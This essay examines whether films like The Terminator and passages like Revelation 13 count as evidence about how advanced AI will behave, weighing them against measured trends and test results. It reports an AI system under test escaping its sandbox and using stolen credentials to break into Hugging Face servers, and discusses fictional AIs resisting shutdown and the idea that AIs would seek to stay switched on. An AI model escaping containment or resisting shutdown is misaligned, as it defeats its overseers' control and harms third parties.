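# Whether fiction and scripture can serve as evidence about how advanced AI will behave

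## The dispute, and what it takes for a text to be evidence

People who try to predict how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave draw on very mixed material. Some of them cite measurements of existing AI systems, or tests in which such systems misbehaved. Others cite a film, a novel or the Bible, and they cite it as a reason to expect something. Four arguments, reduced to a sentence each, give the range:

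- From *The Terminator*: in James Cameron's film of 1984 a military computer network becomes self-aware and sets off a nuclear war against humanity, so a real AI with that much power may well turn on its makers.
- From Revelation 13: the last book of the Bible foretells an image that receives breath, speaks and has people killed for refusing to worship it, and AI now makes such an image possible, so AI may have a part in the end of the world.
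- From a measured trend: the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so by about 2030 they will be able to do many tasks that take a person a month.
- From a test: in July 2026 an AI system that the company OpenAI was evaluating got out of its closed test environment and broke into another company's servers, so more capable systems will be hard to contain as well.

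### Who argues in these ways, and why it matters

Cameron makes the first argument himself. Noor Al-Sibai's *James Cameron Says He Tried to Warn Us About AI* quotes him telling the broadcaster CTV, "I warned you guys in 1984, and you didn't listen." Bruce Golding's *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses* cites a user of X who goes further, calling *Terminator* a documentary series by now. The Associated Press, in WTOP News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), judged that Skynet, the network in the film, looked "more like a forecast" after OpenAI's system got loose.

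Arguments from Revelation vary in how much they claim about AI. In *Is AI the Antichrist?* (2026), the American pastor Greg Laurie argues that the Antichrist, the enemy of God whom many Christians expect to rise to power before Jesus returns, will be a man, not AI. But he reads Revelation 13 as saying that this man's image will speak, and in light of recent robots and AI, he thinks it very possible that AI belongs to the end times. In the sermon *Technology and the Christian 6* (2026), Jordan Jueckstock takes AI to be the modern form of both the beast in that chapter and its speaking image. John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford, is more careful. In Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?* (2020), he compares an implanted chip to the mark that people in the chapter need in order to buy or sell. He also asks whether the image might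 be a partial realisation of human-level AI, and answers that we do not know.

These readings have a large potential audience. Correio Braziliense's *Por que algumas pessoas acreditam que a IA é um Anticristo* (2026) cites a 2022 Pew Research Center survey in which about 40% of American adults, and 47% of American Christians, said they believed they were living in the end times. Many Christians reject these readings, though. The New Testament scholar N.T. Wright warns that AI threatens human flourishing but calls speculation about an Antichrist a "very American" concern, according to The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026).

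The trend comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks that take a skilled person from one second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, the weakest model they tested, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, the strongest, had one of 110 minutes. Their forecast depends on the results carrying over to real software work. METR now warns on the page where it posts new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks.

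During the test, OpenAI's system left its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident as the first of its kind. Logan Graham, who heads a team at the rival developer Anthropic that probes models for dangers, called it the first true AI safety incident, according to WTOP News. Others concluded only that defences need better engineering.

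The dispute matters for policy and for who gets a hearing when governments make it. Golding reports that President Trump has called worries about the risks of AI a hoax, and that the Republican senator Rand Paul blocked a proposal by fellow Republican John Kennedy to require safety mechanisms against AI catastrophes. In surveys by the University of Maryland, 80% of respondents wanted a federal agency to oversee new AI programs. Churches have entered the argument too. Mint's *AI has a god problem* lists a policy statement by the National Association of Evangelicals, a summit held by the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), and an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI that Leo XIV published in May 2026.

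Sceptics use the films to argue against people who worry about AI. Steven Greenhut, in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), remarks that anyone steeped in dystopian movies will find it easy to start planning a bunker after the latest news. That may be true, but even if the argument from *The Terminator* is worthless, any other reasons for alarm are unaffected.

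### How developers train a language model

The trend and the test both concern language models, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers. To make one, developers collect an enormous quantity of text (web pages, books, computer code) and cut it into pieces, each a word or part of a word. They give the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. Suppose the text is "the cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the model gave "mat" a probability of 5%. An automatic procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that probability a little higher. It repeats this for trillions of pieces. To get good at predicting the next piece, the model has to learn grammar, a great many facts, and the habits of every kind of writing in the collection, including fiction and scripture.

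At this stage the model does little besides continue text. If someone types a question, it may well produce five more questions. So developers train it further, adjusting its numbers so that it imitates samples of good answers and favours the kinds of answers that human raters or other models rate highly. They also set it problems in mathematics or programming, where software can check the result, and reinforce whatever led to success. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools so that its output can run a command or open a web page.

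Nobody writes a rule for each thing a finished model does, so developers have to run tests to find out how it behaves. It is fair to ask whether a model can learn bad conduct from the stories about AI in its training text.

### Evidence as a ratio

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false, and evidence against the claim if it is less likely. The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however striking it may be.

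The figures in this example are invented. Before looking at any evidence, a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will turn on its makers. She can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, with AI turning on its makers in 100 and not in the other 900. In each world she picks one AI film at random and sees whether the machines in it rebel.

Suppose 80% of AI films show a rebellion in both sorts of world, because a plot needs trouble whatever real machines are like. Then she sees a rebellion in 80 of the 100 bad worlds and in 720 of the 900 good ones. Of those 800 worlds, 80 are bad, so the probability of a bad world is still 10%, and she has learned nothing about AI from the film.

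Suppose instead that screenwriters have a little insight, so that 82% of films show a rebellion if one is coming and 78% do if it is not. She then sees a film about a rebellion in 82 of the bad worlds and 702 of the good ones, so the probability that she is in a bad world is 82/784, or about 10.5%. The likelihood ratio is 82/78, or roughly 1.05, so the film is evidence, but it raises her estimate by only about half a percentage point.

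By comparison, suppose a safety test finds a certain kind of misbehaviour 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, a ratio of 3. These numbers are also invented. The misbehaviour would appear in 30 of the bad worlds and 90 of the good ones, so seeing it once would raise the probability that the claim is true to 30 out of 120, or 25%. A clean result would also be evidence. It would appear in 70 bad worlds and 810 good ones, which would lower the probability to about 8%.

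About 22 independent films, each with a ratio of 82 to 78, would provide as much evidence as that single bad result. Most appeals to the sheer number of AI films fail because the films are not independent of one another.

### A hundred films, or one

Few people rest their case on one film. They can cite *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 decides to kill the astronauts, along with *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina* and many more. They might argue that even if each film is weak evidence, the evidence adds up.

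It can. The sum is easiest in odds, which set the probability of a claim against the probability of its opposite, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Each further independent observation multiplies the odds again. A hundred films that all show a rebellion, each with a ratio of 82/78, multiply the odds by about 149. The odds are then 149 to 9, a probability of about 94%, so the viewer is close to certain even though each film carries only a trace of insight.

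She should not believe it. The second film has a ratio of 82/78 only if its makers thought of rebellion independently. If they took the idea from the first film, then once the first had shown a rebellion, the second would show one in either sort of world, so its ratio is 1. A hundred films that all copy one original provide no more evidence than the original alone, and the probability stays at 10.5%. With five originals and 95 copies, it would be about 12.5%.

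Real films fall somewhere between full independence and plain copying, but the usual examples borrow a good deal. WTOP News groups Skynet with HAL, the alien queen in *Aliens* and the velociraptors of *Jurassic Park*. Cameron also wrote *Aliens*, as the article points out, so two of the four have the same writer. The article then calls the question behind all of them Frankensteinian, which traces the idea to a single novel from 1818.

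The calculation is also faulty because a list of a hundred rebellions leaves out the AI films without one. If around 80% of AI films show a rebellion, then around 20 in every hundred do not, and each of those is evidence against the claim, with a ratio of 18/22. Counting 80 films with a rebellion and 20 without, and treating them all as independent, gives a probability of 9.9%.

Measurements can depend on one another too. Kwa and colleagues ran their models on a shared set of tasks, so if those tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long. They acknowledge this, so they trust the slope of their trend more than any one model's horizon.

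A less obvious case comes from Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, who told Mint that the more people hear others projecting doom, the more they conclude that the preacher, and the Bible, must have been right. That conclusion would be reasonable if preachers and AI companies had reached their warnings separately. But pastors read the news about AI, and Mint also observes that the technology industry has framed much of the public conversation in language that resonates with Christians, so the two sets of warnings are not independent evidence.

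### What a text is evidence of

Any text is evidence of something, such as what its author believed, the author's culture, or how the world is. The same text can be excellent evidence of one of these and useless as evidence of another.

*The Terminator* is uncertain evidence even of what James Cameron believed when he made it. He now presents the film as a warning, but the Associated Press thinks it unlikely that he intended one, and repeats the legend that the idea came from a fever dream while he had food poisoning. The film is a better guide to culture. In 2016 Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, could speak of a "Terminator conundrum" and expect people to understand him. He meant the problem of machines becoming able to make life-or-death decisions before anyone has agreed on rules for them. His use of the phrase shows how widely the film is known,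 but not how such machines will behave.

Revelation also came out of a particular culture. According to a note in Mind Matters, the book's author wrote to encourage seven churches in what is now western Turkey, partly in response to the cruelties of the emperor Domitian. The book is conventionally dated to around the year 95. A historian can learn from its speaking image something of what Christians under Roman rule feared. Using the image as evidence about AI requires a further link between those fears and how AI will behave, and the fact that people today find AI in the book does not provide that link.

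Preachers find the crisis of the day in Revelation every time. Psephizo's *Who are the antichrist the man of lawlessness and the beast* notes that every perceived crisis since at least the 1960s has provoked speculation about the Antichrist. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University, told Correio Braziliense that his grandmother thought Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist. During the Cold War, people identified the Antichrist with the Soviet Union and communism, and after the attacks of September 2001 some Christians identified him with Islam. Given that record, preachers would find AI in Revelation in 2026 whether or not Revelation is about AI, so the likelihood ratio of their finding it is close to 1.

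A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently written in fun, proposes a more demanding test. It tries to match each symbol in Revelation with a person or institution in the AI industry, and counts the result as evidence if the resemblance goes beyond any plausible coincidence. This is the right kind of test, because it depends on how likely the match would be if the book were not prophecy. But a match may be very likely even then, because a reader who can choose among hundreds of people and companies, and decide afterwards what counts as a horn or a head, could find good matches in any decade. The post itself mentions earlier candidates whose time has passed, including Pope John XV and Saddam Hussein.

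The word "example" can cause a similar mistake. An example is a real member of a class. The break-in at Hugging Face is an example of an AI system escaping a test environment, and an investigator can ask what led to it and how often such escapes happen. An illustration only makes an idea easier to understand, and an invented case can do that as well as a real one. *The Matrix* is an illustration, not an example, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, now on Read the Sequences.

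Those velociraptors are a good example. They learn to open a door, and the scene conveys very well the worry that a captive creature will learn something its keepers did not plan for, but nobody treats it as data about reptiles. Skynet is in the same list, and the temptation to treat it as data about AI is much stronger. One way to check whether an argument uses a story as evidence is to remove the story. If the conclusion then loses support, the argument relied on an invented event as though it had happened; otherwise, the story was an illustration and did no harm.

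None of this means that texts can't be evidence. The paper by Kwa and colleagues and a news report about Hugging Face are both texts, but their contents depend on what happened. If the newer models had failed the longer tasks, the paper's curve would be flatter, and if OpenAI's system had stayed in its sandbox, there would have been no break-in to report. But Cameron's screenplay would have been the same in 1984 whatever AI does in 2035, unless something connected the two.

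### Four ways a text could bear on the future of AI

There are four candidates for that connection, and each needs its own kind of support.

The author may have *foreseen* what was coming, as Cameron claims when he says he warned people. To support that claim, we would want to know whether he, or writers like him, have been right about technology more often than someone guessing would be. One correct prediction proves little, because people have imagined so many futures that some were bound to be close to the truth.

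A text may also carry an *argument*. Cameron told CTV in 2023 that the greatest danger lay in turning AI into a weapon, because that leaves no ability to de-escalate. *Terminator 2* dramatises the point. The military removes human decisions from strategic defence, and nobody can call a halt when the network attacks. Anyone can examine that reasoning without having seen the films, by asking whether automated weapons really do leave commanders less time to stop. The answer doesn't depend on Cameron's foresight or on whether he had a fever. The X user whom Golding quotes also has an argument, that whatever a human being can imagine can happen and sooner or later will. This argument is bad because people can imagine both an AI that wipes out humanity next year and an AI that serves humanity for ever, and at least one of those is not going to happen.

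A third possibility is that the text's source knows the future. Laurie and Jueckstock rely on this, since they hold that the words of Revelation come from God. If so, the likelihood ratio could be enormous, and it would be odd for a believer to give the book no more weight than a screenplay. But to support a conclusion about AI, the passage must also be about the present age, and the reader must have identified its symbols correctly. If someone is 80% sure that the source knows the future, and 80% sure of each further condition given the ones before it (the figure is again invented), the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

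Even people who agree entirely on the first step have trouble with the later ones. Got Questions' *Is artificial intelligence (AI) biblically possible?*, a page of answers for Christian readers, allows that AI may bring about the living image and the mark. It also argues that there will be no singularity, the moment at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human ability, partly because Revelation does not appear to depict one. The page thus uses Revelation as a reason both to expect powerful AI and to doubt that it will become too powerful. Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who has written a book on AI, told Correio Braziliense that AI is a plausible candidate for the Antichrist, but that trying to predict the future is not a very good use of the Bible.

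Finally, a text may *help to bring the outcome about* by changing how readers or machines act. This requires no foresight, sound argument or divine source. For example, developers might train a model on a thousand stories of rebellious machines, and the model might reproduce the behaviour it found there. The stories would then resemble the event, but the resemblance would not show that the writers had foreseen it. A text can also make the outcome it depicts less likely. A film about a runaway defence network might persuade generals to keep a human being in charge of the weapons.

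## The case against generalising from fiction

Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent much of his career warning about the dangers of AI. In his 2007 essay on Read the Sequences, he complains that when he raises the subject, more than half the time people first bring up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He calls this generalising from fictional evidence, which means using invented events to infer what will happen, as if they had been observed. Some people defend the habit by saying that nobody claims the films are true, but a good science fiction writer has already given some thought to the future, and it would be wasteful to ignore it.

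Yudkowsky gives several reasons for ignoring fiction as evidence about advanced AI. His reasons based on what a story is hold up fairly well, but the evidence is much more mixed for those based on how stories affect the minds of people who know they are fiction.

### What a story needs

Storytellers choose plots to hold an audience rather than to predict accurately. Yudkowsky takes his example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Existential Risks* (2002) when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than a future in which human heroes fight off an army of robots, but hardly anyone makes films about sudden extinction because they would be dull to watch.

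Bostrom called the resulting error *good-story bias*. If films, television and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, as he supposes, futures that make good plots will feel familiar and people will overestimate their probability. His remedy is to shift some belief from dramatic possibilities to boring ones.

Bostrom would shift probability towards disasters that are hard to turn into a film, and he thought the total risk might also go up. In his view, discounting highly dramatic scenarios such as robot uprisings need not make AI less worrying, because duller catastrophes matter too.

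Bostrom had no experiment to support the supposition, and he called the research on risk perception messy. Even if he is right, a viewer who learns that films exaggerate robot wars knows that she should lower her estimate of their likelihood, but not by how much. Dramatic events also happen, as the break-in at Hugging Face shows. Still, his point helps to explain why the likelihood ratio of a typical AI film is so close to 1.

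### One plot, many possible futures

Yudkowsky thinks that even if a studio hired excellent forecasters and removed all these distortions, its film would not be an analysis of the future, because a plot follows one line of events and cannot express a probability distribution (a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each). He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, a black discus with 45%, and something else with 5%. Nobody could read a whole novel written this way, so the author has to decide what the character is holding, even if the character doesn't know.

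A novelist might think hard about twenty futures for AI and write about the one she considers most likely, at 10%. The novel would be her honest best guess, but she would still think it 90% likely to be wrong. A reader who has only the novel cannot tell whether she gave that future a 10% or a 90% chance, or that her second choice, at 9%, would have called for the opposite precautions.

This limitation applies to a single story, though. Planners in companies and armies write several scenarios side by side for this reason, and an author can state a probability in a preface. Yudkowsky's premise is right about *The Matrix*, which presents one version of events with no estimate of its probability.

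### Why details persuade

Stories need specific details, and each added detail can only make the whole plot less probable. When a plot is referred to by a short title, such as *The Matrix*, it is easy to overlook how many separate guesses it contains. If a plot has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of coming true given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

People often judge a claim to be more probable when details are added to it. The classic demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman named Linda, who was bright and outspoken and had cared a great deal about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the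 second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the *conjunction fallacy*.

They also tried it on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it seem more than three times as likely.

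Critics of the Linda problem suggest that students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". They also point out that far fewer people answer incorrectly when asked how many women out of a hundred would fit each description. The misreading cannot explain the analysts' result, because each analyst saw only one version.

The same thing happens in *Terminator 2*. The people who run Skynet panic and try to unplug it. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to destroy its enemies at home. Someone who finds "a computer starts a nuclear war" far-fetched may find this version quite convincing because each step explains the next, even though it is less probable. But the conjunction rule only counts against the whole sequence. A powerful AI might resist being switched off without starting a nuclear war, and that possibility is no less likely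 because a screenwriter added a war to the story.

### Where the possibility came from

Yudkowsky's essay also contains a more technical argument about what has to happen before a possibility deserves attention. It measures evidence in *bits*, where one bit is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, which doubles the odds. If there are 1,024 equally likely futures, most of the evidence needed to settle on one is used to reduce the field to four serious candidates, which takes about eight bits. Choosing among those four takes only a few more.

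Yudkowsky treats the future in *The Matrix*, where AIs keep people in capsules, as a claim of about 100 bits, or one possibility among 2¹⁰⁰. About 98 bits of evidence would raise the odds to 1 to 4, enough to make the claim worth discussing, and seven more would raise them to 32 to 1. When someone opens a conversation by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules, they skip nearly all the evidence that should have come first, and the discussion that follows concerns only the last few bits.

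He does not say where the figure of 100 comes from, and it only makes sense for a very specific claim. "People will lose control of AI" covers a great many futures, so it needs far less evidence to be worth considering than the capsules do. The objection is therefore stronger when someone takes more of the plot as a prediction. It would also apply to an equally specific idea from any other source.

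People stop searching for other possibilities once they have a vivid picture in their heads, a problem that may be peculiar to fiction. Yudkowsky thinks stories do the most damage by getting readers to use the author's imagination instead of their own. This surely happens, but a film can also suggest a possibility that people had overlooked, which is harmless as long as somebody then looks for the evidence.

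### Vinge's crippled traveller

The best illustration in the essay is Yudkowsky's own mistake. During a discussion of whether machines could rapidly become far more intelligent than people, someone remarked that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't seem to expect much from connecting brains to computers. The evidence was that Tunç Blumenthal, the most technologically advanced of the time travellers in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, is not all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was arguing as if Blumenthal were a real person.

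He decided he could have said instead that Vinge *chose* to depict the character as crippled, for reasons that may or may not have had to do with what Vinge expected to happen. He allowed that this wording would give the choice appropriate weight as evidence.

The concession is substantial. Elsewhere in the essay he describes a conclusion drawn from *Star Trek* as resting on "literally zero evidence", but by his own account an author's decision can be some evidence. It counts for as much as the author's opinion, discounted by the chance that the decision had nothing to do with that opinion. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist who thought about superhuman intelligence for decades, so his opinion counts for more than most. But he also had a novel to write, and a character who can solve every problem at once makes a plot hard to sustain. His 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological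 Singularity*, is a better guide to what he expected because it did not need a plot.

### Is the danger like *The Terminator*?

Yudkowsky also complains that films set the terms of the debate. A conversation that begins with *The Matrix* becomes one about robot armies and which side will win. It leaves out the variety of minds an AI could have, and how much may depend on how people build the first AIs. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only possibilities. Campaigners have had the same problem. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and other large risks, recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI had a Terminator in it.

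In 2022 skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, told people who worry about AI to stop resisting comparisons to *The Terminator*. These people argue that humanity may build an AI more powerful than itself, and that this AI may not share humanity's goals. In skluug's view, the same two claims make rogue AI a believable plot. skluug therefore thinks they should answer yes when asked whether the danger in the film is real, leaving aside the time travel.

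The post was a response to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had said on a podcast that the real risk doesn't look much like a film in which robots come to hate humanity. Yudkowsky and the writer Sam Harris had made a similar remark in 2018 about machines that turn malicious for no reason. But Skynet doesn't act out of hatred in the first two *Terminator* films. In the first it decides that all people are a threat to it, and in the second it defends itself when its operators try to shut it down. In *2001*, HAL turns on the astronauts because they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

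This is close to what AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*. AIs with very different goals would share some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because a machine can't achieve anything while it is off. So skluug is right about Skynet's motives in the film, and the critics were wrong about them.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. The war between Skynet and the human resistance is roughly even, but a machine much cleverer than people would presumably win at once. skluug accepts this and replies that the real danger is "worse than Terminator", which is a good answer but also an admission that the film misleads. Some researchers also expect a different disaster, in which no single machine suddenly tries to take power.

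The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had been interviewing Piper when she made her remark, took skluug's side in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He would keep the comparison to Skynet but drop the androids, because people who half remember the films think of Arnold Schwarzenegger with a shotgun and immediately need to be told that the relevant part happens off screen. He also finds the third film useful. In it, blowing up the company that was developing Skynet only delayed it, because armed forces compete and another programme will carry on if one stops.

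Yglesias adds that critics of AI risk blame *The Terminator* for the public's fears, and he takes this as a sign that people who share those fears should make use of the film. This is a point about publicity, and he is not sure that publicity matters much.

Most of the replies to skluug were about how audiences would react. A machine-learning engineer or a government official may decide within a minute whether an idea deserves more time, and a reference to Schwarzenegger could take up that minute. Listeners might also suspect that the speaker got the worry from a film. Others objected that people remember the metal skeletons, which suggest that a program without a body must be safe. But at least one person who gives talks on the subject found that the comparison made the danger feel real to listeners, who easily set aside the time travel. Nobody in the exchange had tested these impressions.

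Both sides already believe in the danger for reasons unrelated to the film, and their dispute is about how to explain it. At one point skluug makes a stronger claim, that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might in fact do so, which would make the stories evidence. But a writer only needs to see that a rebellion is conceivable, and it is conceivable whether its true probability is 1% or 90%.

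### Films that nobody believes

Yudkowsky suggests that people who know a film such as *Terminator 2* is fiction still treat its events as a precedent, as though they had happened on another planet a lot like Earth. Someone who has seen three zebras expects the fourth to resemble them. In the same way, he thinks, someone who has watched the Borg, the pitiless half-machine people of *Star Trek*, will expect a person with a computer in her brain to be pitiless too.

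To support this, he cited research on *priming*. He wrote that glimpsing a single word makes related ideas come to mind more easily and strongly influences estimates of probability, so no one can say what effect a two-hour film might have.

Many psychologists would have agreed in 2007, but the evidence from priming research now looks weaker. Experimenters reliably find that people recognise the word "nurse" faster if they have just read "doctor", but bolder claims have held up poorly. In the most famous experiment, students walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it in 2012 with 120 participants, using infrared sensors to time them, and found no difference in walking speed.

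Two years later, for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein and colleagues ran the same 13 experiments on 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. The two effects that failed to appear were both priming effects. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing a picture of money did not make them readier to defend the existing social order. People's guesses about quantities did move strongly towards a number they had just read, an effect called anchoring, but this effect requires a number, and few films offer one. So the priming research does not justify inferring the effect of a whole film from that of a single word.

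A more direct test is to remind people of science fiction and see whether their opinions change. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wonders whether anyone would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made his films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied a similar question and described the results in Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey affected the answers.

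Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same for the label in an earlier survey and concluded that people find these weapons frightening whatever they are called. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. But respondents who had watched a lot of it opposed the weapons more strongly, and their opposition was stronger still when the questions about films came first.

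The result for the whole sample is the best available evidence on Yudkowsky's claim about priming, and it counts against the claim. The result for the enthusiasts is harder to interpret, because Young and Carpenter could not randomly choose who became a science fiction enthusiast, and people who already distrust machines may enjoy films about machines going wrong. The experiment also does not rule out a slow effect on everybody. Nearly all Americans have heard of the Terminator, so a survey cannot compare them with Americans who haven't.

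### False facts from true-to-life stories

Other experimenters have put false statements into stories to test whether readers believe them afterwards. Gerrig and Prentice began this in 1991 with a short story about a student's kidnapping. Its characters make claims about everyday matters, such as whether mental illness is contagious or brushing is good for the teeth, and half of the claims are false. Readers later took longer to judge a statement if they had read the false version of it. In later studies with similar material, readers also agreed with the false statements more than other people did.

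*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) gives the fullest account of what happens next. Appel and Richter changed the setting of the kidnapping story to Heidelberg, added a love story and recruited 81 people in Cologne. Fifty-eight read a version of the story containing eight true and eight false statements, and the other 23 read an unrelated piece of fiction. Half the participants rated their agreement with the statements on a nine-point scale immediately after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later.

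Compared with the control group, people who had read the false versions moved 0.34 points towards the falsehood when tested immediately and 0.61 points when tested two weeks later. True statements made no significant difference at either time. People who enjoyed careful thinking, as measured by a questionnaire, were no less affected by the false statements.

Appel and Richter think that readers absorb a claim along with the story and later forget where they got it. This has some independent support. Marsh and colleagues found in 2003 that readers can usually say which facts came from a story soon after reading it, but do worse a week later.

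It seems well established that stories can plant false beliefs, but the evidence that this effect grows over time is much weaker. Appel and Richter tested different people on the two occasions, about 29 each time. The increase for false statements was 0.27 of a point, only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily have arisen by chance. They found a statistically significant change in the gap between true and false statements, but part of that came from a small rise in agreement with the true ones.

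*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 experiments, nearly all about health, that compared a story with a factual message, such as a brochure, and tested people immediately and again later. The stories were slightly more persuasive overall, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 later, a difference well within chance. An advantage of 0.14 means that the average person who got the story was more persuaded than about 56% of those who got the factual message. For beliefs, as opposed to attitudes and intentions, the immediate advantage was 0.02, which is not detectably different from zero. People do learn falsehoods from stories, but there is little sign that they learn them more readily from a story than from a brochure.

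These experiments also differ from the case of *The Terminator*. Readers absorbed incidental statements about the ordinary world, and nobody in Cologne came away believing in the kidnapping. Trusting novelists on such incidental details is usually sensible, because they get most of them right. A viewer has no such reason to trust a film about how a self-aware computer would behave. If the experiments apply to AI at all, they suggest that people are most likely to pick up background assumptions, such as that a computer becomes dangerous at the moment it becomes conscious.

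Fiction may have more influence on what people are willing to accept. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made participants more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. There was no evidence that the stories reduced participants' trust in politics.

Stories may also have more effect on people whose opinions are less settled. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a study in which people worked with an AI to write imagined episodes about policy risks. The closer the risk felt to a participant, the more that person's attitudes differed from those of a control group. The relationship was stronger for a risk involving satellites than for cuts to science funding (a coefficient of 0.62 against 0.41), and science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The paper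 says only that the result is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, films probably did more to shape views of AI in 2007, when few people had used any, than they do now. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, also describes the influence of such stories as complex and heavily dependent on context.

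### Fiction in government

Averages over a thousand people are a poor guide to how a film will affect a president. On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Fred Kaplan tells the story in *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later, at a meeting about something else, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

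It would be hard to accuse Reagan of generalising from fictional evidence, because the film prompted his question and Vessey based the answer on the state of the Pentagon's own systems. The film was also better informed than most, as its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into networked computers.

Asteroid tracking is a similar case. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win political support for it. But astronomers had already watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public had a real collision to think about before the films came out.

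It is less clear whether fiction influenced Joe Biden's AI policy. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Reed said that if the president had not been concerned already, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. But Reed said Biden had also seen fake images of himself and learned how software can clone a voice, so he might well have signed the same order without seeing the film.

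The European Parliament went further than either president and put fiction into the text of a resolution. The resolution, passed by 396 votes to 123 in February 2017, asked the European Commission for new civil-law rules on robots. Its opening references to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague are harmless decoration, but it later treats Asimov's laws of robotics as principles addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm.

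Yglesias quotes the standard objection to this rule in Slow Boring. A machine that followed it strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent the slightest risk to anybody, and one that followed it loosely would need human judgement to know when it applied. Asimov wrote stories about difficulties like these for decades. The Parliament acknowledged that nobody can convert the laws into machine code and directed them at the engineers instead, who must work out what the rule requires.

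## How well storytellers have predicted

Asimov also made forecasts outside his fiction, which makes him a useful test of how well storytellers predict. In 1964 he described the world of 2014. He correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by then, and that people would read documents and passages from books on their telephone screens. He also wrongly predicted that cars would float a foot or two above the road, and that televisions would show life-size ballets inside revolving transparent cubes.

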